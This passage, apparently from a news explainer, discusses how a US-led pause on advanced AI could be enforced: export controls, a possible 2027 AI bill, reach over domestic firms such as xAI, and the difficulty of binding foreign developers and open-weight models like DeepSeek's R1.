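The US government can hold up models quickly without a dedicated law, as it did when export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its models. But because those controls were designed for exports, companies have little idea which test they have to pass or how to get permission to restart. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of AI companies signed this autumn, encourages evaluators inside companies, but Parekh counts it among the industry's voluntary steps.

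Congress may try to do more in 2027. Parekh reports that Democrats will control both houses from January and that Democratic senators are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. President Trump would have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override a veto. He has rejected calls for a pause and signed an order to curb state AI laws.

### How far the law can reach

An American law could apply to xAI whether or not Musk wanted to take part in the pause. Inspectors could visit its data centres, courts could freeze its money, and executives who defied an order would risk punishment. A start-up founded during the pause would face the same enforcement if it was large or capable enough for the law to cover it. The founders could move abroad, but they would need chips, staff and another government willing to host them.

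Foreign developers are much harder to reach. An American regulator can't inspect Moonshot's offices in Beijing. It can only threaten to cut the company off from things under American control, such as customers, cloud services and chips.

Foreign companies often follow a large market's rules to keep access to it. A Chinese carmaker will fit different headlights to sell in Europe because the change is cheap. But pausing costs a developer money everywhere. Suppose a Chinese developer earns 20% of its revenue in the countries that require a pause. It loses that 20% if it refuses, but if it obeys, it may have to hold back its best models from all its customers and let its domestic rivals overtake it. Unless those rivals have to pause too, the developer may be better off leaving the regulated market.

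A market rule also covers only what a company sells, not everything it trains. The developer could offer European customers an older model that had passed the tests while it continued training a dangerous one at home. To prevent this, regulators would have to require inspections of the company's other work as a condition of market access, and the Chinese government could forbid those inspections.

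A national ban does little to restrict an AI model whose weights have been published. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the company's R1 model and run it on their own machine.
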